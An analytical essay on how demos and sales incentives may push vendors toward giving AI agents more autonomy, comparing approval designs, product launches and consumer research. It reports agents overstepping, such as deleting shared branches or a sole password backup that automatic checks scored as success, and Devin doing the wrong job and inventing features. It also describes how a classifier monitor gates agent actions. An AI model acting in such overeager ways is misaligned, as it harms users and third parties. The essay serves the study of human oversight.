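# How demos and product incentives push developers toward granting AI agents more autonomy

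## Acting, proposing and approving: the choice and the argument

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Its developer has to decide how much autonomy to give it, meaning how much it may do before a person must decide something. In a direct-action design, the agent acts without waiting for a person's approval. In a proposal-and-review design, the agent presents a plan, an action or a finished change, and a person decides whether the proposal takes effect.

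Companies sell both kinds of product, and at least one prominent agent has switched from one to the other. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users to approve most actions at the start of 2026, but by the end of the year it no longer did so by default. One explanation is commercial. An agent that does the job without asking makes a better demonstration and is easier to sell, and the people who choose the setting don't bear all the harm from its mistakes. If that is right, agents end up with more autonomy than buyers and others affected by the mistakes would choose if they knew about that harm. Less damning explanations are that models have improved and that human approval may never have caught many mistakes.

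### One request under five designs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of times the company's agents overstepped. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a parallel line of work in a code repository. Some branches exist only on a developer's machine, while others are on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

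When an agent acts directly, its command runs and the user finds out afterwards, possibly from a colleague. If the command destroys data, recovery depends on whether somebody still has a copy.

With action approval, the user approves or rejects a single action, such as one shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), before it runs. Listing the branches changes nothing, so that command would normally run without a prompt, but the delete command would wait for approval. A careful reader could catch the mistake at that point, although the command's text doesn't show who still needs which branch.

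With plan review, a person checks the agent's intended steps before work begins. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can open the plan in a text editor and change it. A step such as "Delete old branches from the server" would appear in ordinary English, and the user could remove it before the agent carried it out.

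In output review, a person checks finished work before anyone merges, sends or publishes it. In software this usually happens through a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes that a colleague reads before it joins the main code. Output review works poorly for deleting a branch, because the deletion takes effect as soon as the command runs. The agent would instead have to give the user a list of branches to delete or a script to run. Review works better for code edits, since version control keeps the earlier state and a person can inspect the change afterwards.

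Automated approval replaces the person with a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks proposed actions. In Claude Code's version, auto mode, reads and ordinary edits inside the project folder skip the check. Anthropic points out that people can review those edits through version control. Most other actions go to the classifier. As Anthropic first built it, a fast filter tuned to over-block checks each action, and only those it flags get a slower check that uses reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. In the branch case, auto mode should block the deletion because the request was vague and the action destructive and irreversible. The agent is then told of the refusal and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a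 row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to prompting the user. Because no person decides on ordinary actions, this still counts as direct action, though a guarded kind.

Products combine these designs. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026. Fifteen of them paused for a person's approval while running. Sixteen let people restrict which files, tools or networks the agent could reach, and fourteen let them write standing rules.

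Products differed in what they required the person to approve. Claude Code and Manus, a general-purpose agent, asked for approval of individual commands. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, asked for approval of the plan and then of the finished pull request. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked for approval when an action would leave its sandbox, the walled-off part of the machine in which it works. Plans and line-by-line displays of changes gave reviewers the most information, but Wang and colleagues found that these came with the rarer kinds of approval, while the everyday prompt showed one raw command. Many products also offered an "always allow" button. Each click expands what the agent may do from then on, and only two systems had any way to narrow those permissions again.

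Wang and colleagues' survey reported that no production system relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. That finding is now out of date, because Claude Code's auto mode does this. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as an optional research preview in March 2026.

### Permission and ability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues for separating what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do, which are easy to confuse. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and treats it as a choice that developers make for a given set of abilities. A very capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with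 nobody watching.

Current products build the distinction into their controls. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the surrounding software enforces permission rules rather than the model. An instruction in the prompt may change what the model attempts, but does not change its permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* divides Codex's controls into a sandbox mode, which limits what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which sets when it must ask for approval.

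A test case in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) shows why skill alone is not enough to decide how much autonomy an agent should have. The researchers gave Claude Code a casual cleanup request in a folder of five files, which included trash, project files, and a backup holding the only copy of the passwords to a live system. The agent deleted all five. The automatic check for success passed because the trash was gone, and an ordinary capability benchmark would also have counted the run as a success. The paper classes the error as a failure to infer the scope of the user's authorisation, "not capability". It defines an action as overeager if it falls outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises and either changes something or reads from a location that the researchers had marked as sensitive.

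*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Some of the scales it compares grade the agent's performance, from automating a single task to doing every task without oversight, so a better model can look more autonomous even when its permissions haven't changed. Other scales grade the user's role, including one by Feng and colleagues that defines five roles.

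| User's role | Division of work | Control the product must offer | Example, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | A request or approval from the user before the agent acts | Microsoft Copilot |
| Collaborator | Both plan and do the work; the user can edit or take over | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
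| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give feedback richer than yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck or before a consequential action | Approval prompts, with conditions the user can set | Devin |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research system |

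The word "approver" can be misleading because Feng and colleagues use it for a user whom the agent rarely interrupts. A user who answers a prompt before every command has control closer to an operator's, even though the agent does the planning.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) used these roles to describe 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025 and found that many products spanned several. With ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its user, the user's role ranged from collaborator to approver, and the agent asked before steps such as checkout. With Comet, Perplexity's browser, the role was between approver and observer, because the user had no easy way to steer the agent between sending a request and the agent finishing. With HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, people were operators, collaborators or consultants during design and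 observers once an agent ran on automatic triggers. A level of autonomy therefore describes a product in a particular setting, which somebody has to choose.

### Who chooses the setting

Three parties can make this choice. The vendor, which builds and sells the agent, picks the default setting. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, can set a policy for its staff. Individual users can adjust what the policy leaves open.

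According to Anthropic, a Claude Code session started in a terminal takes its mode from the launch option if the user types one, otherwise from a settings file, and otherwise from the built-in default. An administrator can set a starting mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off altogether. As Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced, new sessions on several individual and team plans began in auto mode from 14 August, while large-enterprise customers still had to opt in. By November auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, where sessions start with manual approval.

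OpenAI set different limits for Codex, which by default edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking but needs approval to edit outside the folder or reach the network. Those requests go to the user unless someone reroutes them to an automatic reviewer. In OpenAI's own deployment of Codex, a configuration file turns on the automatic reviewer, and a separate requirements file requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox.

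The distinction between the parties matters for assigning responsibility. A user who runs an agent unattended may have sought out that setting, accepted it from an employer, or never noticed it.

### Direct action inside, review at the end

Direct action and review can also be combined in one piece of work. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe that has an agent build and check pricing pages in auto mode, so engineers see only the finished pull requests. Nuro, a self-driving company, leaves research agents running overnight in the same way. Developers can also switch to direct action after reviewing a plan. When Claude Code presents a plan, one of the choices is "Yes, and use auto mode."

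In such cases, it is often hard to settle whether "the human is in the loop." At Adobe, a person reviews every page change but not the commands that produced it. This is sensible when the finished change contains everything that matters. It protects much less against side effects during the session, such as a deleted branch or a file sent to the wrong place, because they don't show up in the pull request.

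Output review may also depend on settings outside the agent. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. But it lets the agent push changes straight to the main branch of the repository it is working in, unless the server's protection rules forbid it. A team that relies on final review needs a server rule, or an added rule in Claude Code, that requires it.

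### The argument for a drift toward excess

Parts of the commercial explanation appear in earlier work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that firms will face intense competitive pressure to delegate authority to AI systems as these grow more capable, though it is about the whole economy rather than the design of one product. Feng and colleagues suspect that research stays focused on automating tasks partly because benchmarks reward agents for finishing alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper from the research institute Data & Society, contends that current ways of building and deploying agents weaken the human oversight they are supposed to support. The argument below combines these claims and applies them to products.

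1. Direct action demonstrates better than review.
2. Buyers and investors respond to what vendors demonstrate and claim.
3. Users keep or extend the autonomy that a product offers them.
4. Vendors earn more, or lose fewer customers, when agents run unattended.
5. The costs of mistakes return too weakly to the people who decide.

Therefore, products drift toward excess autonomy.

Excess autonomy means autonomy beyond what people would choose if they knew and took into account all the downsides, including those for third parties. An increase in autonomy is therefore not excessive in itself. An agent with no supervision may be fine in a sealed test environment, where its mistakes affect nobody. Autonomy can also be too low, as when someone has to approve forty harmless commands in a row.

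Buyers may grant agents too much autonomy for two reasons, and the argument's premises cover both. They may underestimate the harm an agent can do because they have seen a recording of it tidying a repository in a minute, but not of the afternoon someone spent restoring a lost branch. Or they may judge the harm correctly but ignore it because the lost branch belonged to someone else. The claim about users' habits explains why users would use the autonomy they are offered, and the claim about vendors' income explains why vendors would not hold back from offering it.

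The argument depends mostly, though, on the claim that the consequences of an agent's mistakes have too little effect on whoever chose its autonomy setting. If that person promptly felt the full consequences of every mistake, a flattering demo might fool a buyer once, but the buyer would then reduce the agent's autonomy. Without this claim, the other premises give reason to expect more autonomy, but not to conclude that it is too much.

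### Two rival explanations

According to the better-models explanation, autonomy has grown but is not excessive, because people delegate more to agents that make fewer mistakes, as they would to a new colleague who had proved reliable. If so, autonomy should rise soon after better models appear, and mostly on tasks where errors have fallen. Anthropic found that between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It reasons that capability alone would have produced sharp jumps, and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also played a part. The smooth growth is evidence against the simplest version of the better-models explanation, but it gives little support to the commercial argument, because well-founded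 trust would also build gradually. A sharper test would be whether autonomy rose on tasks where the agents' error rate had not improved.

The other rival explanation is that human review was never very effective. If people approve nearly everything, removing the approval prompt gives up little protection, and an automatic check may do better, as it did in Anthropic's own tests. If this explanation is right, vendors will drop the kinds of review that catch little, keep or strengthen those that catch a lot, and see no increase in harm. If the commercial argument is right, vendors will also drop effective review wherever it slows the product down. Whether they keep plan review and output review is therefore better evidence for choosing between the two explanations than whether they keep the command prompt.

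Careless approval is weaker evidence than it looks that people are simply bad at reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that extended use of AI systems degrades the abilities that oversight requires. If so, poor review is partly a result of how vendors design their agents and how organisations deploy them. Watching people click through today's prompts cannot distinguish between these explanations, but comparing those prompts with a carefully designed review process could.

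Both rival explanations could be true alongside the commercial argument, and the most useful evidence is what people choose when they know the risks and bear the losses. If deployers reduce autonomy after an incident, or after a contract makes them liable, that would support the charge that agents are given too much of it. Anthropic runs auto mode as the default for its own staff, and an AI company absorbs much of the loss when its agent deletes one of the company's own code branches. That counts somewhat against the charge, though a vendor also has reasons to be seen using what it sells.

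## What a demonstration shows and what it hides

Vendors usually introduce an agent with a short video or a live demonstration. The first premise of the commercial argument is that an agent that acts directly looks better in that setting than one that proposes actions for review. This could be true even if every recording were honest, because the benefits of review rarely show when a run goes well.

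### Why unattended work films well

In a video of an agent directly cleaning up old branches, viewers see someone type a request, commands scroll past without interruption, and a long list of branches become a short one. If the work took two hours, the editor can skip to the end without losing anything, since nobody had to do anything in the meantime.

With review, the agent stops while a person reads the list of branches, wonders who still needs the third one and perhaps writes to a colleague. This is dull to watch, so an editor may cut it, but then viewers see only a click on an "approve" button, which makes the person's part look like a formality. Showing a person at work also weakens the sales message, because buyers want an agent mostly to save them work.

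On a good run, review also leaves the result unchanged. The branches were safe to delete, so the reviewer agreed and they were deleted a few minutes later. Viewers would see the point of the review only if the agent proposed deleting something important and the reviewer stopped it, which few vendors want to show in a launch video.

Writers on technology noticed the appeal of demos long before AI agents. Lunenfeld (1998), who had worked at trade shows for the computer graphics industry, recalled that he never felt so in control of a digital system as in "demo-mode", running through set routines. Presenters of commercial software sometimes simulate or exaggerate a function, or follow a path through the program that happens to work. *The Problem with Product Demos* argues that companies end up designing "wow moments" instead of tools that fit into daily routines. One of its examples is the first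 iPhone presentation, for which Apple hard-coded the signal bars because the real signal was unreliable. These observations are about technology in general and don't compare agents that act on their own with those that ask first, but they make it plausible that how well a product demos affects its design.

### What one good run leaves out

Suppose an agent completes 30% of the tasks it receives. The vendor records ten attempts and publishes the best. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the vendor has about a 97% chance of recording at least one success. A buyer who then gives the agent 20 similar tasks should expect about 6 successes.

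| Agent's success rate | Chance of at least one good take in ten | Expected successes in a buyer's 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1 |
| 14% | 78% | about 3 |
| 30% | 97% | 6 |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 12 |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 18 |

A buyer learns almost nothing from the best of ten takes about whether an agent succeeds 30% or 90% of the time, because the better agent is only about 1.03 times as likely to succeed at least once in ten tries. A single live attempt at a task the audience picks is far more informative, because the better agent is three times as likely to pass it.

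The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, some tasks are harder for an agent than others, so a vendor can also choose which task to show. An agent might succeed every time on three tasks in ten and never on the others. A vendor that films one of the three could repeat the demonstration live as often as anyone liked, and the agent would still fail most of the buyers' own tasks.

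Showing only successful takes makes a product look better whether it acts directly or proposes actions for review. It still favours direct action, because the discarded takes are the ones where a reviewer would have been useful. In the remaining takes, both designs reach the same result, but the one with review is slower.

A recording also shows little about how long it takes to check the agent's work, since a presenter who knows in advance that the result is right can skip the checking. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, checking the agent's version takes 20 minutes, and the buyer redoes every failed task by hand. At a 30% success rate, the average task takes 20 minutes of checking plus 70% of an hour of rework, or 62 minutes, so the buyer would be slightly better off without the agent. Delegation saves time only if the success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the time by hand,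 or one third in this case.

Rare, severe errors are even harder to see. If one task in a hundred ends in an accident that takes 40 hours to repair, repairs add an average of 24 minutes per task. That could cancel most of the time an otherwise good agent saves. The vendor would discard a recording that contained such an accident, and a buyer who tried 20 tasks would have only an 18% chance of seeing one.

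Developers seem to care about what the recording omits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) sorted developers' answers to a question about coding agents' autonomy. Reliability came up in 66% of the answers. A video can make an agent look reliable, but measuring reliability takes many runs. Seeing what the agent does and why came up in 35% of the answers, limits such as permissions and approval checkpoints in 34%, and ways to undo mistakes in 19%. One participant asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log".

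### Devin, from launch video to daily use

Cognition announced its coding agent Devin on 12 March 2024 in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), which presented the agent through a series of recordings. In one, Devin built an interactive website and put it online. In others, it fixed a bug in an algebra library and, given only a link to a repository, set up the training of a language model. Most readers could only join a waiting list. The post also mentioned $21 million of funding in a round led by the venture capital firm Founders Fund. In April, Founders Fund led another round, which valued Cognition at $2 billion.

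The launch post reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real issues in open-source software, so it failed about six times in seven. An agent with that success rate would have a 78% chance of producing at least one good take in ten attempts. The number of attempts Cognition made for its recordings isn't public.

In *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, an analysis for the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely pointed out that outsiders had only the videos and the accounts of a few people with access. He suspected that Cognition claimed its agent could replace engineers because it had few other ways to get noticed. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, already had more than 1.3 million paying developers, who would have little reason to switch to a similar assistant from a startup. This is one commentator's guess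 about motives, but it would explain why Cognition's launch emphasised an agent working alone rather than a somewhat better assistant.

Most of the criticism was about a recording that showed Devin doing a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports that Cognition called it "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle". In April 2024 Carl Brown, a veteran developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a rebuttal, and the client who had posted the job also made a video.

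80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reports that the client had asked for detailed instructions for running an existing computer-vision model on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the client's post, which didn't include the request for instructions, and told it to "figure it out". Devin wrote code, debugged it and compiled a report, none of which the client had requested. One of the errors it fixed on screen was in a file it had created. The work took many hours, while Brown did what the client wanted in about 30 minutes. 80 Level nevertheless called the tool powerful and blamed the presentation. Cognition doesn't appear to have answered these criticisms publicly.

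An ordinary viewer saw an agent work alone and finish. Nothing in the video would have shown them that it had done the wrong job, because they hadn't read the client's post. Plan review might have caught the mistake, since someone with the post at hand could have seen that Devin planned to write code instead of instructions.

Answer.AI, a company that often experiments with AI tools for developers, ran a fuller test of Devin. Its team thought the early demos were compelling but found few detailed accounts of people using the product, so they tried it on their own work (*Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, 2025). Devin first moved data from a Notion database into Google Sheets in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention. It then successfully built a planet tracker that a team member requested using only his phone.

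*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* documents 20 tasks the team tried over the month, with 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. The first two tasks both succeeded, so anyone who had stopped there would have seen a perfect record and come away with the wrong impression. If the 3 successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, the chance of the first two both succeeding would have been under 2%. The team more likely started with something straightforward, as most people would. Twenty tasks is a small sample, compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 5% to 36%, but the result is close to Cognition's own benchmark score, which appeared in the launch post and was a better guide to Devin's performance than the videos beside it.

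The failures also caused problems that no launch video showed. When asked to do something that the hosting service Railway doesn't support, Devin spent more than a day trying and invented nonexistent features. It produced a visual theme for a web page that seemed to work until the team noticed that the colours came from the default theme. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, gave up, and wrote it in about 90 minutes. The biggest problem for planning was that the team couldn't tell beforehand which tasks would succeed. They went back to tools such as the code editor Cursor, where the developer guides the work step by step.

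Those results describe an early version. Cognition later switched to a newer Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, and Anthropic reports that Devin's merged pull requests per week then rose 3.5-fold. Cognition (2026) announced in December that daily merged pull requests had risen another 95% since September and that annualised revenue had passed $1.4 billion. The bank Citi has deployed Devin to 14,000 engineers. A new product, Devin Bots, maintains a whole area of a company's software, for instance by turning every bug report into a shipped fix. Stanciuc's *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (2026) reports that the latest funding round valued the company at triple its value in May. Its rivals have grown too. SpaceX bought Cursor this year at a value of $60 billion, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *再融200亿！全球最贵AI编程独角兽诞生，三华人创业，超越Cursor* (2026).

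Sales on that scale are hard to explain by a misleading video from 2024. Customers who have used an agent for months know things about it that they couldn't have learned from a demonstration, and the jump after a change of model fits the better-models explanation. However, these figures come from vendors, and the number of merged changes can rise because customers assign more tasks, even if the success rate stays the same.

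Cognition has also given a demonstration that holds up much better. In September 2026 its engineer Eric Lu used Devin to develop and run the software that factored RSA-260, at the time the largest number from a set of code-breaking challenges that anyone had publicly factored. The question was whether it could be done, so one success settled it. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors, whereas most everyday software work is harder to verify.

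### Benchmarks as public demonstrations

A benchmark score is more informative than a video because it includes failures, but it is still a public demonstration, and most coding benchmarks test agents working unattended. In SWE-bench, the agent receives a repository and the text of an issue, then edits the code. The issue counts as resolved if the code passes automatic tests. There is no user to consult, so an agent that stops to ask which of two behaviours the maintainers want gets no credit, although a maintainer might prefer it to one that guesses.

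When Cognition launched Devin, it presented working without human help as a strength. Its headline comparison was between Devin's score of 13.86% and the 1.96% scored by the best earlier system working unassisted. When people told earlier models exactly which files to edit, the best score rose to 4.80%, almost two and a half times as high. That gain from a small amount of human help could have been an argument for a collaborative product, but Cognition used the assisted score in its launch post to show how far ahead Devin was without any help.

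Scores are easy to repeat because they fit in a sentence. Contrary Research's profile of Cognition compares Devin's 13.9% with 1.7% for GPT-4 and 4.8% for Claude 2. The same passage describes Devin as executing entire software projects, which overstates the ability of an agent that resolved about one issue in seven.

Agents have improved so much since then that these scores are only of historical interest, but the problem remains at higher scores. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks will complete 20 in a row only about 36% of the time, and the score doesn't show whether the remaining failures are harmless. Automatic tests can also pass a harmful run, as they did in the cleanup experiment with the deleted passwords. Unless a benchmark records how much a person had to check or subtracts points for damage, vendors who compete on its score are competing over how often their agents finish tasks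 unattended.

### How people judge products before and after use

Marketing researchers have studied a related gap between what attracts buyers and what satisfies them. In 2005 Debora Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust published three experiments on what they called feature fatigue. The products were digital audio and video players, and the participants were undergraduates, in groups of 130 to 190 according to CBS News' *Feature Fatigue Hits Gadget Users*.

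AcaWiki's *Feature Fatigue* summarises three experiments. In the first, participants judged models with different numbers of features. They expected the models with more features to be more capable but harder to use, and both experts and novices chose them anyway. In the second, participants put together their own product. Most chose many features, even though they again expected each addition to make the product harder to use. The third compared judgements of simple, medium and feature-rich models before and after use. Participants gave more weight to capability before use and to ease of use afterwards.

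*Which Features Increase Customer Retention?* (Hamilton, Rust and Dev, 2017) describes a comparison in which participants at first leaned towards a video player with 21 features over one with 7. After a series of tasks, those who had used the 21-feature player were less satisfied than those who had used the simpler one, and less likely to say they would choose it again. *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (Smith School of Business, 2006), published by the researchers' university, gives overall figures: 66% preferred the model with the most features before use, and 56% preferred a simpler model after use. The two figures come from different studies, so they don't track one group changing its mind. A large minority still wanted the model with the most features after trying it.

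A later experiment by Hamilton and Thompson comes closer to comparing a demo with a trial. In *Test-drive* (2007), people chose between a music player that came with more songs and one that was easier to use. Those who had only read about the players tended to choose the one with more songs, while those who had tried them tended to choose the easier one. Two weeks later, most people in both groups preferred the easier player. The researchers argue that reading a description makes people think abstractly about what a product could do, while using it makes them think concretely about what it takes to get that benefit. After an unrelated task that encouraged concrete thinking, people who hadn't tried the players chose like those who had.

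Buyers may be able to correct the error without a trial. Joseph Goodman and Caglar Irmak found in five studies that before buying a product, people don't usually estimate how often they'll use its features. When they did, they shifted towards simpler products and were more satisfied with their purchase, according to *iPhone 5* from Washington University in St. Louis. *Biases in Valuation vs. Usage of Innovative Product Features* similarly found that players would pay a lot for a version of a computer game with new controls, then made little use of the controls because learning them took effort.

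AcaWiki's *The Social Utility of Feature Creep* summarises research in which people who had tried the products moved towards feature-rich options when others could see their choice and towards simpler options when they chose in private. A manager who picks an agent for a department chooses in front of others, which might make the impressive option harder to turn down even after a disappointing trial.

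These studies support the general point that people who haven't used a product pay more attention to what it can do than to what using it will be like. They don't establish that trying an agent makes people want less autonomy. Extra features give the user more buttons and menus to deal with, whereas extra autonomy reduces the user's work. If people care more about ease of use after trying a product, trying an agent could make letting it act directly more attractive.

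There is some evidence of that. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who programmed with a coding agent and people who used a chatbot. Users rated the agent as more helpful and easier, and preferred it even though they recognised that they understood their code less well. Most still wanted to be able to switch between the two. The Answer.AI team instead moved towards tools that kept the developer in charge, probably because their agent kept failing in ways they could see. People who try an agent learn about its frequent, visible drawbacks, so they correct an inflated idea of its success rate fairly quickly. They learn much less about rare accidents or harm to other people, neither of which a student faces when choosing a music player.

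The chatbot comparison only roughly resembles the choice between designs, and its participants were users, not buyers. No experiment appears to have shown buyers two versions of the same agent, one that acts directly and one that proposes actions for review, and recorded which they chose. A good experiment would show some buyers a polished success and others the results of 20 unselected tasks, including checking time and damage, to see whether the preference for direct action persisted in the second group.

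### Putting review on screen

Review can look good in a demonstration too. A plan in plain English takes seconds to read, and a presenter who deletes one step and watches the agent adapt seems to be in control. A finished change can be shown as a before-and-after view of a web page. Cognition did some of this in 2024, when Wu's post described Devin as ready to "independently complete tasks for you to review" and advertised that it reports progress and accepts feedback. Cognition now cites merged pull requests in its funding announcement, a measure that counts changes customers have accepted into their code.

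The reply works best for output review. A video can follow the agent from request to pull request without a pause and end with a person approving the result, so the vendor gives up almost nothing. Plan review adds a short pause near the start. Action approval is much harder to present well because it interrupts the middle of the work, and viewers would not sit through forty prompts. A vendor that wants a good demonstration therefore has a reason to remove the prompts but little reason to remove the pull request.

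As with the deleted branch, though, a final review can come too late. Even when a video includes a review, the presenter usually approves something that had no problems, so viewers learn that they can check the agent's work but don't see a case where they need to.

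## Agent launches and the claim of autonomy

The second premise of the commercial argument is that buyers and investors respond to what vendors demonstrate and claim. If vendors believe this about autonomy, their launch announcements should mostly show agents working alone and should not mention any need for human approval. The announcements of 2025 and 2026 fit the first prediction much better than the second.

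### Eight launches compared

The eight launches below are a small, hand-picked sample. Half come from OpenAI, and one of those, ChatGPT Wallet, is a payment method for agents rather than an agent itself. The sample deliberately includes vendors that advertised confirmation steps, since those count against the premise. Proportions in such a sample mean little, but the vendors' wording and choice of examples are still informative.

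Most of the details come from the vendors' own pages. OpenAI's pages are *Introducing Operator* (2025), *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), *Introducing dots* and *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Google (2025) announced Antigravity, a platform for coding agents. Nelle and Robbins announced a new version of Cursor's cloud agents in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* presents a personal assistant. The details about the Chinese agent Manus come from press reports by Rai, Zhu and Chan (2025) and TechNode (2025).

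| Launch | What the agent did in the announcement | Words for autonomy | What people were to check or approve | Default or early behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Shopped for groceries from a photographed list | "independently" | Orders and emails; users enter passwords and card details themselves | Asks before submitting an order or sending an email |
| Manus, March 2025 | Screened résumés | "truly autonomous" | Nothing, in the press reports | Asked for approval of individual commands by April 2026 |
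| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Planned a breakfast and bought the ingredients; made a slide deck | "from start to finish" | "actions of consequence" | Asks before a purchase; the user must supervise emails |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | Wrote a feature, launched the application and tested it | "without synchronous human intervention" | Plans, screenshots and recordings | Recommended a middle setting, with some approvals |
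| Cursor cloud agents, February 2026 | Built a feature and filmed itself testing it | "The next level of autonomy" | The finished pull request, with a video | Works alone in its own virtual machine; a person decides what ships |
| dots, September 2026 | Scheduled meetings, arranged travel, debugged systems | "always-on" | Access, permissions and some actions | In one early test, answered a bookkeeper and drafted an email to a lawyer |
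| Claude Duet, October 2026 | Handled an inbox, a calendar and follow-ups | "proactive" | Whatever "needs you" | Requires approval before certain actions |
| ChatGPT Wallet, November 2026 | Paid for purchases | None; the selling point is security | Purchases | Requires a security check for every purchase |

All of the eight vendors' announcements except Manus's described something for people to check or approve, but the claim of independence usually came first. OpenAI introduced Operator in its opening paragraph as an agent that works "independently" and described the confirmations further down, under safety and privacy. *Introducing Operator* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defining agents the same way in the launch video: "You give them a task and they go off and do it." OpenAI's page on dots, its always-on assistants, opens with a section called "Dots can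 work on their own" and has "You're always in control" as its fourth section.

That order is only weak evidence about what sells, because a company announcing a product naturally starts with what is new. In January 2025, an agent that could operate a web browser was newer than a confirmation prompt.

Manus is the best example of demos and product incentives pushing developers toward granting agents more autonomy. Its co-founder Yichao Ji called it "truly autonomous", and Rai and colleagues contrasted this with other agents that need supervision. In a four-minute demo, Manus screened résumés, which TechNode likened to the work of a human intern. TechNode attributed the excitement to a shift away from assistants that mainly offer suggestions. However, the demo may have involved less autonomy than the slogan implied, because an intern who screens résumés normally hands the shortlist to someone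 who decides whom to call. Wang and colleagues also found that by April 2026 Manus prompted users to approve individual commands. The company may have added those prompts after the launch, but a product described as "truly autonomous" can evidently still require users to approve many of its actions.

### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI's four launches span 22 months, long enough to see which controls lasted. Operator first went to subscribers paying $200 a month. In the launch livestream, a user uploaded a photo of a handwritten grocery list and asked Operator to buy everything on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025). Operator was supposed to ask before placing an order. It also required the user to watch closely on email and financial sites, and OpenAI trained it to refuse banking transactions.

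ChatGPT agent replaced Operator six months later and kept most of these limits. OpenAI wrote that "you're always in control" and listed permission before purchases among its safeguards. It also said that the new agent's overall risk was higher than Operator's because it had more tools and more users. OpenAI ended the announcement by promising to keep adjusting "the amount of oversight required from the user" to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. This could mean more oversight, but asking the user more questions rarely makes an agent more useful.

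Dots are much more independent. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the announcement, each dot has its own cloud computer and can work around the clock and connect to more than 4,000 apps. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel and debugging among the jobs OpenAI advertised. Yet when OpenAI gave dots a way to pay in November 2026, its one-sentence description of the service mentioned user approval. OpenAI built the service with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, which have their own reasons to care whether a customer meant to buy something.

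The agent therefore still needed approval for purchases even after it could do much more and run for much longer. This fits the explanation that vendors drop the checks that catch little and keep the ones that matter. It doesn't rule out the commercial explanation, since buyers hardly notice one tap before a payment and might well refuse to give the agent their card details without it.

Requiring users to watch an always-on agent is harder than requiring them to approve its actions. OpenAI could ask Operator's users to watch because they were already at the screen. Anthropic's Claude Duet keeps working across a user's apps when their devices are off, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026). People buy such an agent so that they don't have to watch it. Developers can still require approval because a request can wait on the user's phone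 until they look.

### Launches that advertised restraint

Two days after Anthropic announced Duet, EconoTimes mentioned the approvals in its headline. Three days later, *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported Anthropic's account of the approvals, the checks on sensitive data and the isolation of the browser. Anthropic offered the preview only to invited American subscribers, so these limits were among the first things most readers learned about the product.

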